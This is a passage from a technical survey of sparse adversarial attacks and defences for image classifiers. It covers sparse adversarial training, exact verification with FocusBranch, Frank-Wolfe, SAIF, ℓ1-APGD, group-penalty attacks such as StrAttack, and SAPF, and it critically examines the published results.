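The table also suggests that training on sparse perturbations helps. Zhong and Liu's sAT is adversarial training with Sparse-PGD, run for 20 iterations on each batch of images. A variant, sTRADES, trains the network to classify the original images correctly and to give similar predictions for the original and attacked versions.

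They adapted the attack to these short runs. It picks one of its two gradients at random for each batch, and it redraws its selection of pixels after ten iterations without change instead of three. It also uses a larger budget than the later tests. The two networks in the GRS comparison were trained with a budget of 120 pixels and tested with a budget of 20.

The next table gives Zhong and Liu's results for sparse-AutoAttack with 20 pixels on the full CIFAR-10 test set. Ranges cover several models.

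| Training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ attacks | 84.6–92.4% | 5.3–6.7% |
| Against ℓ2 attacks | 89.8–95.2% | 4.9–14.1% |
| Against ℓ1 attacks | 76.2–80.7% | 16.8–16.9% |
| Against PGD₀ | 77.5–90.0% | 2.4–4.5% |
| Against Sparse-PGD (sAT) | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| Against Sparse-PGD (sTRADES) | 89.8% | 61.7% |

The sTRADES network keeps more than four times as much accuracy under attack as the best ℓ2-trained one, and loses only about four points on unattacked images compared with ordinary training. Sparse training alone does not guarantee robustness to sparse attacks. The better of the two networks trained on PGD₀ examples mostly learned to resist that one weak attack, keeping 61.1 per cent accuracy under PGD₀ but only 4.9 per cent under Sparse-RS.

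The sTRADES network has the same problem to a lesser degree. Its robust accuracy is above 80 per cent under Sparse-PGD, the attack used in its training, but 58.0 per cent under GRS. Part of its apparent robustness is therefore gradient masking, in which training makes the gradients misleading without removing the adversarial examples. But most of that robustness remains under attacks that check the true loss.

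The advantage also holds at other budgets. In tests with the earlier version of GRS, the sAT network kept 71.2 per cent with 5 pixels, 57.3 with 10 and 19.7 with 30, compared with 45.2, 22.5 and 0.4 per cent for an ℓ∞-trained network.

### What exact verification can certify

A failed attack doesn't prove that an image is safe, since a stronger attack might succeed. Combining the results of GRS and sparse-AutoAttack puts the sTRADES network's accuracy at 56.3 per cent, lower than either attack does alone. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the label.

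*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) constructs such proofs for pixel budgets. There are 2.4 trillion ways to choose 5 pixels from a 28 × 28 image, so the verifier has to rule out many sets at once. It first computes a linear function of the pixels that is never above the true margin, because the worst perturbation of a linear function is easy to find. The verifier works out the most that each pixel can lower the function, then subtracts the largest of these reductions, as many as the budget allows, from the function's value on the original image. If the result is still above zero, the image is safe.

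If the result is not above zero, the linear bound may be too loose, so FocusBranch splits the problem into smaller ones. Suppose the margin is 0.85, the budget is two pixels, and five pixels can lower the linear bound by 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The worst pair lowers it by 0.9, so the first check fails. The verifier can then check the pairs containing each pixel separately. Pairs that include the third pixel lower the bound by at most 0.8, and pairs that include the fourth or fifth by at most 0.6, so all of these are safe. Only the pair of the first and second pixels still needs to be checked.

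The linear bound is usually also tighter on a smaller problem, so a split often settles cases that the first bound could not. If FocusBranch has fixed all the changed pixels and still has no proof, it passes the case to an exact solver, which either proves it safe or finds an adversarial image.

Fixing pixels one at a time can create a huge number of cases, so FocusBranch can also use larger sets of pixels and require only that a certain number of the changes fall inside each set. It chooses the sets so that together they cover every possible combination. Before it starts, it tests a sample of cases to estimate which way of splitting will be fastest.

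Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 13 small networks, using budgets of 3 to 6 pixels on 11 of them and only 3 pixels on the other two. They first discarded images for which an attack had found an adversarial example. FocusBranch proved that 99.8 per cent of the remaining cases were safe with 3 pixels, 98.8 per cent with 4, 86.6 per cent with 5 and 57 per cent with 6. The 5-pixel result was 641 of 740 cases, compared with 375 for the best earlier verifier. Most runs had a time limit of half an hour per image.

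Attacks and proofs together can determine robust accuracy exactly. One convolutional MNIST network classified 94 of 100 images correctly. Attacks with 5 pixels broke 27 of these, and FocusBranch proved the other 67 safe, so robust accuracy on this sample is 67 per cent. With 6 pixels, it is between 55 and 62 per cent.

The gap between the number of images that survive attacks and the number that can be proved safe also depends on training. Deng and colleagues started with a fully connected MNIST network and trained it further to resist changes of a few pixels, producing a second network. When attacks could change 5 pixels, 68 of 100 images survived on the first network and 70 on the second. FocusBranch could prove 47 images safe on the first and 61 on the second. The additional training made robustness easier to prove, but had little effect on the number of successful attacks.

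These proofs do not yet cover the models or budgets used to compare attacks. The largest network that Deng and colleagues verified has 34,688 neurons, and they tested it on only ten MNIST images with a budget of 3 pixels. Their one CIFAR-10 network has 4,852 neurons. At the same budget, five images remained to be verified for that network, and FocusBranch proved four of them safe. These experiments provide no lower bound for the much larger sTRADES network at 20 pixels to compare with the 56.3 per cent that survives the attacks.

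## Frank-Wolfe attacks and the shape of the allowed set

The set of perturbations that an exact pixel budget allows is hard to search with continuous steps. An attacker can instead choose a convex set, in which the average of any two allowed perturbations is also allowed. The Frank-Wolfe method, published by Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe in 1956, works on such sets. The shape of the set largely determines how many elements a Frank-Wolfe attack changes.

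### Linearise, minimise, move part of the way

Suppose an attack wants to minimise a loss L over a set S of allowed perturbations. It starts from δ = 0 and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current δ. For any other perturbation v, the loss is then roughly L(x + δ) + g·(v − δ).
2. Find the v in S with the lowest value of g·v. The routine that does this is the linear minimisation oracle (LMO).
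3. Move a fraction γ of the way there: δ ← (1 − γ)·δ + γ·v.

A common schedule sets γ to 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on. γ shrinks because v usually lies at the edge of S, where the linear estimate may be poor.

PGD can step outside the allowed set S and then has to project back onto it. Frank-Wolfe needs no projection because every new δ is an average of allowed perturbations and so stays in S. This matters when projection is slow. Projecting onto an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball takes one formula and onto an ℓ1 ball takes a sort, but there is no efficient projection for a norm such as ℓ1.5. The LMO has a formula for all of these norms.

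An attack also needs a way to measure its progress. Without a limit, it could watch the gradient shrink towards zero. With one, the best perturbation often lies at the edge of S, where the gradient is still large but following it would break the limit. The usual measure is therefore the Frank-Wolfe gap:

G(δ) = max over v in S of g·(δ − v)

The Frank-Wolfe gap is the fall in loss that the linear estimate predicts for moving all the way to the LMO's answer. The attack already computes the gradient and the LMO's answer at each step, so finding the gap takes almost no extra computation. The gap is never negative, and it is zero only if no small move within S would lower the loss to first order. For a convex loss, the current loss is above the minimum over S by at most the gap. A neural network's loss is not convex, so when the gap is zero, the attack may be stuck at a point that does not minimize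 the loss.

### The LMO for three sets

Take the gradient g = (0.1, −0.7, 0.3, 0.05).

If the ℓ∞ norm of v can be at most 1, each element can take any value from −1 to 1, regardless of the others. Each can lower g·v by up to |gᵢ|, so the LMO moves every element by the full amount against its gradient, which gives v = −sign(g).

If the ℓ1 norm can be at most 1, the absolute values of the elements can add up to at most 1. As in SparseFool, the best choice is to put that whole amount on the element with the largest |gᵢ|.

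The third set allows an ℓ1 norm of at most 2 and an ℓ∞ norm of at most 1. The element with the largest |gᵢ| can now receive only one unit, so the LMO assigns the second unit to the one with the next largest.

| Allowed set | LMO's answer v | g·v | Elements changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ at most 1 | (−1, 1, −1, −1) | −1.15 | 4 |
| ℓ1 at most 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | −0.70 | 1 |
| ℓ1 at most 2, ℓ∞ at most 1 | (0, 1, −1, 0) | −1.00 | 2 |

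For an ℓp norm with p strictly between 1 and infinity, the entries of v are proportional to |gᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). With p = 2, they are proportional to the gradient. With p = 1.01, the power is 100, so the third element in the example changes about 10⁻³⁷ times as much as the second. A change that small is lost to rounding when a computer adds it to a pixel value, though it is not exactly zero. FWnucl uses a nuclear norm ball, for which the LMO returns a rank-one matrix.

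### One new element per step

On the ℓ1 ball, the LMO always returns a vector with a single non-zero element, so an attack that starts from zero changes at most T elements in T steps. In the example, the first step uses γ = 1 and gives δ = (0, 1, 0, 0). If the third element has the largest derivative next, the second step gives (0, 0.33, −0.67, 0). If the second element then has the largest derivative again, the third step gives (0, 0.67, −0.33, 0), so three steps have changed two elements.

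This is close to a saliency attack, since every step picks the input with the largest derivative. But JSMA fixes each chosen input at its maximum value, while Frank-Wolfe shrinks all earlier changes at every step to make room for the new one. The basic method rarely shrinks a change to exactly zero, but two variants, away-step and pairwise Frank-Wolfe, can remove an earlier change completely.

Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, measured this sparsity on a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 94.4 per cent. The basic method changed 1.0 elements on average after one step, 2.37 after five and 2.78 after ten. The away-step variant changed 2.79 after ten. On a logistic regression model for MNIST, whose gradient hardly changes direction, three steps almost always picked the same pixel, so they changed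 1.01 pixels on average.

These perturbations were very sparse but did little damage. The largest ℓ1 budget on CIFAR-10 was 64/255, about a quarter of one element's range, and ten steps lowered accuracy only to 92.1 per cent. PGD lowered it even less, to 94.2 per cent, while changing 2,957 of the 3,072 elements.

Korotkova and Katrutsa also report that Frank-Wolfe was about a hundred times faster than PGD. Avoiding the projection can't explain this, because the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) was also over a hundred times slower than one Frank-Wolfe step. FGSM takes a single step along the signs of the gradient, which needs about as much computation as one Frank-Wolfe step.

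### A Frank-Wolfe attack that was not sparse

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (published at AAAI 2020), brought the method to adversarial attacks for a different reason. They argued that PGD's projections leave its perturbations at or near the edge of the allowed set, and therefore larger than necessary. The paper derives the LMO for general ℓp balls but tests only the ℓ∞ ball, where the LMO moves every element with a non-zero derivative, so the attack is not sparse.

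Their attack replaces the gradient with a running average, m ← β·m + (1 − β)·g, to steady the LMO's answers. With a limit of ε, each step is

δ ← δ − γ·ε·sign(m) − γ·δ

The last term pulls the image back towards the original. One step from zero with γ = 1 is exactly FGSM.

Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest gap over T steps is at most

√(2·C·K·D²·(L₀ − L*)/T), with C = (3 − β)/(1 − β)

where K limits how quickly the gradient changes, D is the diameter of the allowed set, L₀ is the starting loss and L* is the lowest possible loss. Since the bound falls as 1/√T, halving it takes four times as many steps. Averaging the gradients makes the guarantee worse: with β = 0.9, C rises from 3 to 21 and the bound becomes 2.6 times larger, although the averaging sped up the attack in practice. The proof also assumes a smooth loss, which neural networks in general do not have.

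The tests were targeted attacks on 1,000 MNIST and 250 ImageNet images. All three attacks in the table succeeded every time. The distortion is the largest change to any element, averaged over images.

| Attack | MNIST steps | MNIST distortion (limit 0.3) | ImageNet steps | ImageNet distortion (limit 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 0.277 | 8.7 | 0.049 |
| FGSM repeated with momentum | 4.0 | 0.279 | 5.0 | 0.049 |
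| Frank-Wolfe | 3.3 | 0.256 | 4.8 | 0.019 |

Frank-Wolfe's low ImageNet distortion of 0.019 is more likely due to the step size than to avoiding projections. After t steps with a fixed γ, each element can have moved by at most ε·(1 − (1 − γ)ᵗ). On ImageNet γ was 0.1, so five steps could move an element by at most 0.02. PGD moved by up to 0.03 per step and could reach the limit ε in two steps. On MNIST, where γ was 0.5, most of the advantage disappears.

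A black-box version estimates the gradient from the network's scores on slightly altered images. On ImageNet, it succeeded on 98.4 per cent of the images with an average of 15,099 queries. The best competing attack, which combined PGD with estimated gradients, succeeded on 88.0 per cent with an average of 26,303 queries.

### SAIF: a soft mask and a limited perturbation

Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), in *SAIF*, used Frank-Wolfe to limit both the number of changes and their size. Like Sparse-PGD, SAIF writes the perturbation as a product δ = s ⊙ p of a mask s and a magnitude p. SAIF's mask is soft, with a value between 0 and 1 for each element. The attack solves

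minimise L(x + s ⊙ p) subject to ‖s‖₁ ≤ k, 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ 1 and ‖p‖∞ ≤ ε

Both limits define convex sets with simple LMOs. For the mask s, the LMO sets the elements with the most negative derivatives to 1, up to k of them, and the rest to 0. It never sets an element to 1 unless its derivative is negative. For p, it returns −ε times the signs of the gradient. Each iteration computes both gradients at the current point, then moves s and p the same fraction of the way toward their LMO outputs. This fraction shrinks over time, and SAIF also halves it until the loss improves.

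The limit on the mask allows more than k elements to change. With k = 2, the LMO might return (1, 0, 0, 1) in one step and (1, 0, 1, 0) in the next. Their average, (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5), still sums to 2 but changes three elements. The published algorithm has no step that cuts the mask back to k non-zero entries, although Imtiaz and colleagues report success rates for at most k changed elements.

The table compares SAIF's untargeted success rates on 5,000 ImageNet images with those of GreedyFool, SparseFool, a black-box search called SA-MOO, and PGD₀ with a limit on magnitude.

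| Attack | Inception-v3, 100 elements, any change | ResNet-50, 100 elements, any change | Inception-v3, 1,000 elements, change up to 10/255 | ResNet-50, 1,000 elements, change up to 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIF | 100% | 100% | 89.0% | 95.0% |
| GreedyFool | 35.3% | 42.1% | 40.5% | 74.7% |
| SparseFool | 32.1% | 17.8% | 38.9% | 69.5% |
| SA-MOO | 38.1% | 54.8% | 5.0% | 18.0% |
| PGD₀ | 5.7% | 12.3% | 11.2% | 11.6% |

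In targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 200 elements and no limit on magnitude, SAIF succeeded on 84.0 per cent of the images, Homotopy-Attack on 18.2 per cent and GreedyFool on 1.2 per cent. With 600 elements, SAIF reached 100 per cent in 15 seconds per image, and Homotopy-Attack reached 91.0 per cent in 1,500 seconds per image.

Several of the baselines did suspiciously badly. Homotopy-Attack reached 100 per cent on Inception-v3 but failed on every ResNet-50 image at every budget, so something probably went wrong in those runs. PGD₀ fooled ResNet-50 on only 12.3 per cent of the images with 200 elements, but in Croce and colleagues' experiments it left ResNet-50 with a robust accuracy of 18.8 per cent using 50 pixels, or at most 150 elements. In GreedyFool's own tests on Inception-v3, the attack needed a median of 27 pixels, or at most 81 elements, so it should fool that network on more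 than a third of the images with 100 elements.

SAIF's CIFAR-10 results also raise doubts about how it counts changed elements. Imtiaz and colleagues report that it fooled a VGG-16 network on 91.2 per cent of the test images by changing a single element. A one-element change is a special case of a one-pixel change, and Su and colleagues' one-pixel search succeeded on at most 35.2 per cent of the original test images with other networks. VGG-16 may have been unusually fragile, but a mask whose values sum to 1 across many elements would also explain the result.

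Imtiaz and colleagues claim that SAIF's perturbations reveal a network's most vulnerable pixels, and support this by comparing the changed elements with hand-drawn boxes around the main object. Their score is the overlap between these elements and the box, divided by the total area they cover. SAIF scored 0.126 and the best competitor 0.006. However, the score is higher for larger perturbations as well as for better-placed ones. An attack that changes 200 elements, all inside a box of 20,000, scores only 0.01.

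### ℓ1-APGD and the range of pixel values

Like many sparse attacks, SAIF uses an ℓ1 limit in place of a limit on the number of changed elements. The LMO for the ℓ1 ball changes one element at a time, which seems to justify this substitution, but it doesn't account for the range of valid pixel values. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) derives the best step when every element must stay between 0 and 1. The rule is the same as for the third set above, except that each element has its own limit.

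In the four-element example, suppose the image is (0.3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.8) and the ℓ1 budget is 1. The second element has the largest derivative but can rise by only 0.4. The third can fall by 0.5, and the first falls by the remaining 0.1. The best step is therefore (−0.1, 0.4, −0.5, 0), which changes three elements instead of one. Croce and Hein calculate that, for random images, the number of elements the best step changes is on average more than twice the budget. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 12, that is more than 24 elements.

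The pixel range also affects projection. Earlier ℓ1 attacks projected onto the ball and then clipped the result, which can leave most of the budget unused. Suppose a gradient step has raised two elements by 1.0 and 0.4, the first can rise by only 0.1 before leaving the pixel range, and the budget is 0.6. Projecting onto the ball gives (0.6, 0), and clipping leaves (0.1, 0). The nearest perturbation that satisfies both limits is (0.1, 0.4). Croce and Hein show that finding it takes about as much time as the ordinary projection.

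Their attack, ℓ1-APGD, uses this exact projection. Its first updates change a fifth of all elements, because updates to only two dozen elements would make slow progress. It then makes the updates sparser, based on how many elements the best perturbation so far changes. A stronger version runs the first 30 per cent of its steps with three times the budget, the next 30 per cent with twice the budget, and the rest with the actual budget.

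### Norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2

In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) wanted to show users what would have to change in a picture for an adversarially trained classifier to assign it to another class. They found that ℓ1 perturbations could be too sparse, giving single pixels unnatural colours, while ℓ2 perturbations also changed the background. They chose ℓ1.5 as a compromise and, because there is no efficient projection onto the ℓ1.5 ball, developed Auto-Frank-Wolfe. This attack respects the pixel range and adapts its step size to the number of steps available.

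Eighteen machine-learning researchers looked at the results for 94 images. They called 38.2 per cent of the ℓ1.5 images realistic, compared with 23.5 per cent for ℓ1 and 33.8 per cent for ℓ2.

In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tested values of p from 1 to 2 on nine architectures and four data sets. For each p, they set the budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. They used ℓ1-APGD for p = 1 and Auto-Frank-Wolfe for larger values of p, starting at 1.01.

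Besides the ℓ0 count, they measured sparsity with the Gini index, familiar from studies of income inequality, and the Hoyer measure. For N elements the Hoyer measure is

(√N − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√N − 1)

The sparsity score is 0 if all elements change equally and 1 if only one changes. Tiny changes barely affect it. On a CIFAR-10 image, ten equal changes score 0.960, while one change of 1 together with 999 changes of 0.0001 scores 0.998. The second perturbation therefore counts as sparser, although its ℓ0 count is 1,000 instead of 10.

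ℓ1-APGD was less sparse than Auto-Frank-Wolfe at p = 1.01 for most models by the ℓ0 count. The ranking by the other two measures is unclear, because Duhme and colleagues first describe the ℓ1-APGD perturbations as noticeably less sparse and later as sparser. If the later description is right, which attack looks sparser depends on the measure.

The Gini and Hoyer measures also peaked near p = 1.3, and for adversarially trained models this peak was their highest value. Duhme and colleagues attribute the peak mainly to the change of algorithm. That can explain a jump between p = 1 and p = 1.01, but not a rise from 1.01 to 1.3, because they used Auto-Frank-Wolfe throughout that range.

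The ℓ0 counts are clearer evidence that an ℓ1 limit does not guarantee sparsity. On Transformers, attacks with p near 1 changed a large share of the image, and after adversarial training they changed almost all of it. It helps explain this that budgets were set to bring accuracy down to a third, so more robust models got larger budgets, and a large ℓ1 budget leaves room for changes nearly everywhere.

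### Capping the change to each element

A perturbation can be concentrated because it has a low ℓ0 count or because a few changes dominate it. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether ℓ1 attacks depend on concentration. They kept the ℓ1 budget B and added a cap c on the change to any element, so the allowed set is the third set in the LMO example, further restricted by the pixel range. The cap forces the attack to spread its budget over more elements. On CIFAR-10, with B = 4 and c = 16/255, the attack must change at least 64 elements to use its full budget.

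They ran ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE (an earlier ℓ1 version of PGD) and FMN (a minimum-norm attack). For each combination of attack and network, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95 per cent of the uncapped success rate. In all 18 combinations with ordinarily trained networks, a cap of 32/255 or less was enough. The next table shows four of the ℓ1-APGD results. Effective support is ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals k when δ has k nonzero entries of equal magnitude.

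| Network | Cap | Success without cap | Success with cap | Median effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 2.5 times larger |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 11.3 times larger |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 8.4 times larger |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% | 7.5 times larger |

In two rows, the attack appears to do better with the cap. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed some successful perturbations. On ResNet-50 with a looser cap of 64/255, more searching reduced the capped attack's lead from 4 percentage points after one run to 2 after five.

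The cap spread the changes over more elements even when the total change was the same. Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on each successfully attacked image, using the same total change as the capped attack. On ResNet-50, the median largest change to an element was 0.46 without the cap and 0.016 with it, and the median effective support was 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it. For these networks, the concentration seems to come mostly from how the attacks search, since widely spread perturbations with the same total also work.

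The attack has to enforce the cap during its search. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished FMN perturbations to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, only 3.8 per cent still succeeded, compared with 91.9 per cent when FMN enforced the cap from the start. Clipping removes part of the perturbation without making up for it elsewhere.

Adversarially trained networks gave mixed results. On XCiT Transformers trained against ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ1-APGD lost more than 5 per cent of its successes under every cap, even 64/255. On the CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein had trained against ℓ1 attacks, it lost less than 5 per cent under a cap of 32/255. But it had few successes on that network to begin with, fooling it on only 8.7 per cent of the images without a cap and 8.4 per cent with one.

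## Penalising groups of pixels instead of single ones

The attacks described so far often change single pixels scattered across the image. To favour sticker-like patches instead, an attack can divide the image into groups of neighbouring pixels and add a penalty for each group it changes.

Xu, Liu and colleagues introduced this idea in *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018), presented at ICLR in 2019. They designed their attack, StrAttack, as a compromise between two older ones. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack keeps the total change small but alters almost every pixel, while the one-pixel attack alters a single pixel drastically. Xu and colleagues argue that people may notice either kind of change.

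### The group penalty and the group count

Write δ_G for the part of the perturbation that lies in group G. Two measures describe how many groups a perturbation uses:

- **group penalty:** the sum of ‖δ_G‖₂ over all groups
- **group count, ‖δ‖₂,₀:** the number of groups in which ‖δ_G‖₂ is not zero

If every group holds one element, the group penalty is the ℓ1 norm and the group count is the ℓ0 count. With larger groups, both measures depend on how the changed elements are distributed among the groups. The table shows this for four elements that each change by 0.1.

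| Position of the four changes | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Group penalty | Group count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one group | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| In four different groups | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4 |

Changing another pixel adds less to the penalty if its group already contains changes. If a group has size 0.5, changing one more of its elements by 0.1 raises its size to √(0.25 + 0.01), or about 0.51. The same change in an untouched group adds the full 0.1, about ten times as much. This difference arises only because the penalty adds up the sizes of the groups rather than their squares, which would sum to ‖δ‖₂² however the pixels were grouped.

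### The shrinkage step

Like the ℓ1 norm, the group penalty has a simple proximal operator, a step that trades staying close to a given point against lowering the penalty. For a group with current values q, it solves

minimise τ‖y‖₂ + (ρ/2)·‖y − q‖₂²

and the solution is

y = max(0, 1 − (τ/ρ)/‖q‖₂)·q

The ratio τ/ρ acts as a threshold. Suppose it is 0.2. The group (0.3, −0.4) has size 0.5, so the step multiplies it by 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6, which gives (0.18, −0.24). The group (0.09, 0.12) has size 0.15, which is below the threshold, so both its elements become zero.

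A small change can survive if the other changes in its group are large enough. An element of 0.05 in a group of size 0.5 shrinks to 0.03, but it would become zero if it were alone in its group. The step therefore leaves each group either untouched or changed nearly everywhere. It also reduces the size of every surviving group by 0.2, including groups that the attack needs at full strength.

### StrAttack: a separate copy for each term

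StrAttack is a targeted white-box attack. With the logits Z and the target class t as before, it solves

minimise c·max(max_{j≠t} Zⱼ − Zₜ, 0) + γ‖δ‖₂² + τ·Σ_G ‖δ_G‖₂

subject to every pixel in its valid range and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Without the group penalty and the limit ε, this is Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack.

A sliding mask of r × r pixels, covering all colour channels, defines the groups. It moves S pixels at a time, so if S equals r, the groups tile the image without overlapping. Xu and colleagues used a 2 × 2 mask for MNIST (196 groups of 4 elements) and CIFAR-10 (256 groups of 12 elements), and a 13 × 13 mask for ImageNet (529 groups of 507 elements).

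Each part of this problem is easy to handle alone, but there is no simple formula for a step that handles all of them together. StrAttack therefore uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which gives each part its own copy of the perturbation and gradually forces the copies to agree. The copy δ handles the ℓ2 term, w the limits, y the group penalty and z the classifier's loss L. Three further vectors, the multipliers u, s and v, record how far δ, w and y have differed from z so far. One iteration has five updates:

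1. Shrink everything a little to lower the ℓ2 term: δ ← (z − u/ρ)·ρ/(ρ + 2γ).
2. Compute z − s/ρ, clip it to the valid range and to ±ε, and store the result in w.
3. Compute z − v/ρ, apply the group shrinkage with threshold τ/ρ, and store the result in y.
4. Move z towards the other copies and against the gradient of the loss: z ← [η·z + (ρδ + u) + (ρw + s) + (ρy + v) − ∇L(x + z)] / (η + 3ρ).
5. Update the records: u ← u + ρ(δ − z), s ← s + ρ(w − z) and v ← v + ρ(y − z).

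The first three updates do not depend on one another, so they can run in parallel. Only the fourth uses the classifier, and it needs just one gradient. Xu and colleagues set ρ = 1 and start η at 5, so the first step moves z by an eighth of the gradient. η then grows, which makes later steps smaller.

The multipliers allow a group to return after the shrinkage step has removed it. Suppose that ρ = 1, the threshold is 0.2, and the classifier's gradient holds the earlier group of size 0.15 at that size in z. The first iteration sets the group to zero in y and stores the difference of 0.15 in v. In the second, the shrinkage step starts from 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30 and leaves 0.10. In the third, it starts from 0.35 and leaves 0.15, so y and z agree. Meanwhile, v pulls the group in z towards zero, so the group survives only if the gradient is strong enough to counteract this pull.

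StrAttack depends on this accumulation. Xu and colleagues recommend τ = 2 and ρ = 1, which gives a threshold of 2. Even when every pixel in a 2 × 2 greyscale group goes from black to white, the group's size is only 2, so without the multipliers, thresholding would set every group on MNIST to zero.

### Overlapping groups and refinement

If the mask moves by less than its own width, the groups overlap. On a 4 × 4 image, a 2 × 2 mask that moves one pixel at a time produces nine groups, and each of the four central pixels belongs to four of them. The shrinkage formula then no longer works, because it would scale a shared pixel by a different factor for each of its groups.

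StrAttack solves this by making one copy of y for every group. Copy i shrinks group i and leaves the other elements unchanged, and update 4 combines the copies. This uses more memory. On CIFAR-10, a 3 × 3 window that moves two pixels at a time has 225 positions in the image, so the attack has to store 225 copies of y, each with 3,072 numbers, instead of one copy.

A refinement stage then keeps the pattern of changed elements, sets the smallest 3 per cent of the non-zero changes to zero, and runs ADMM again on the remaining elements without the group penalty. The remaining groups can then regain the strength they lost in the shrinkage step, or lose changes that are not needed to cause the misclassification. This stage succeeded for 73 per cent of the perturbations. It can also refine the output of other attacks, because it requires only a pattern of elements to leave unchanged.

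### StrAttack against Carlini and Wagner

Xu and colleagues compared StrAttack with Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack on 1,000 MNIST images, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, with nine target classes per image. The ImageNet classifier was Inception-v3. The table gives the averages for a random target class. Both attacks succeeded every time.

| Data set | Attack | ℓ0 (elements) | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
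|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 | 493 | 21.3 | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| MNIST | StrAttack | 119 | 18.1 | 2.16 | 0.47 |
| MNIST | StrAttack, overlapping | 157 | 16.2 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 | 2,956 | 12.1 | 0.347 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10 | StrAttack | 487 | 7.1 | 0.353 | 0.050 |
| CIFAR-10 | StrAttack, overlapping | 562 | 7.1 | 0.328 | 0.047 |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 | 263,140 | 198 | 0.68 | 0.030 |
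| ImageNet | StrAttack | 52,328 | 152 | 1.06 | 0.075 |

StrAttack changes far fewer elements than Carlini and Wagner's attack and has a lower ℓ1 norm on all three data sets. Xu and colleagues also claim that it does no worse in the other norms, but their table only partly supports this. On ImageNet, its ℓ2 norm is 56 per cent larger than Carlini and Wagner's and its ℓ∞ norm is two and a half times as large. They write that StrAttack has the lower ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, but the table shows the opposite.

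With overlapping groups, StrAttack's perturbations on CIFAR-10 have a slightly lower ℓ2 size than those from the attack designed to minimise that size, so the latter cannot be the smallest possible. StrAttack also changed more elements with overlapping groups than with non-overlapping ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the overlap, but the overlapping windows were 3 × 3 and the non-overlapping ones 2 × 2, so the larger groups may be responsible.

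Carlini and Wagner's attack depends on the small changes it spreads over the image. When Xu and colleagues kept only its largest changes, as many as StrAttack makes, just 6.7 per cent of the perturbations still worked. Sparsity therefore has to be part of the search from the start.

StrAttack looks much less sparse than attacks that minimise the number of pixels changed. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack changed an average of 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 410 on Inception-v3 when the target class was random. The elements that StrAttack changes must lie in at least 162 and 17,400 pixels respectively. The two papers used different images, but this can hardly explain so large a gap.

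In return, the changes should be more coherent, but the evidence for this is thin. Xu and colleagues show heat maps in which the changes gather on meaningful parts of the picture. In one, StrAttack makes a classifier label an ostrich as a unicycle, and the changed blocks resemble the frame of a unicycle. But they do not report how many groups the attack changes on average. Each block holds 507 elements, so their ImageNet count of changed elements implies that the attack changes at least 103 of the 529 blocks for a random target. For the easiest target class, the attack changed 14,462 elements, which span at least 29 blocks.

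Against an adversarially trained MNIST network, StrAttack was about as successful as two attacks designed for an ℓ∞ limit. It succeeded on 10 per cent of the images at a limit of 0.3 and on 99 per cent at 0.4. It changed 279 pixels, while the others changed 654 and 723. Retraining a network on StrAttack's examples gave no more protection than retraining it on Carlini and Wagner's. StrAttack still succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 sizes of its perturbations were 2.61 and 2.58, up from 2.16 on the original network.

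### SAPF: a yes-or-no choice times a magnitude

A group penalty controls the number of changes only indirectly, through the weight τ. *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2020) sets the number directly. Its attack, SAPF, writes the change to each pixel as a magnitude times mᵢ, which is 1 if the pixel changes and 0 otherwise. The mᵢ must add up to k, a number the user sets in advance. SAIF and Sparse-PGD later used the same kind of product.

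Because the choices are whole numbers and the magnitudes are not, this is a mixed-integer problem, and such problems are usually very hard. SAPF turns it into a continuous one with a method called ℓp-box ADMM. The method replaces the rule that every mᵢ is 0 or 1 with two conditions. Every mᵢ must lie between 0 and 1, and, in the version with p = 2, the n choices must satisfy

Σᵢ (mᵢ − ½)² = n/4

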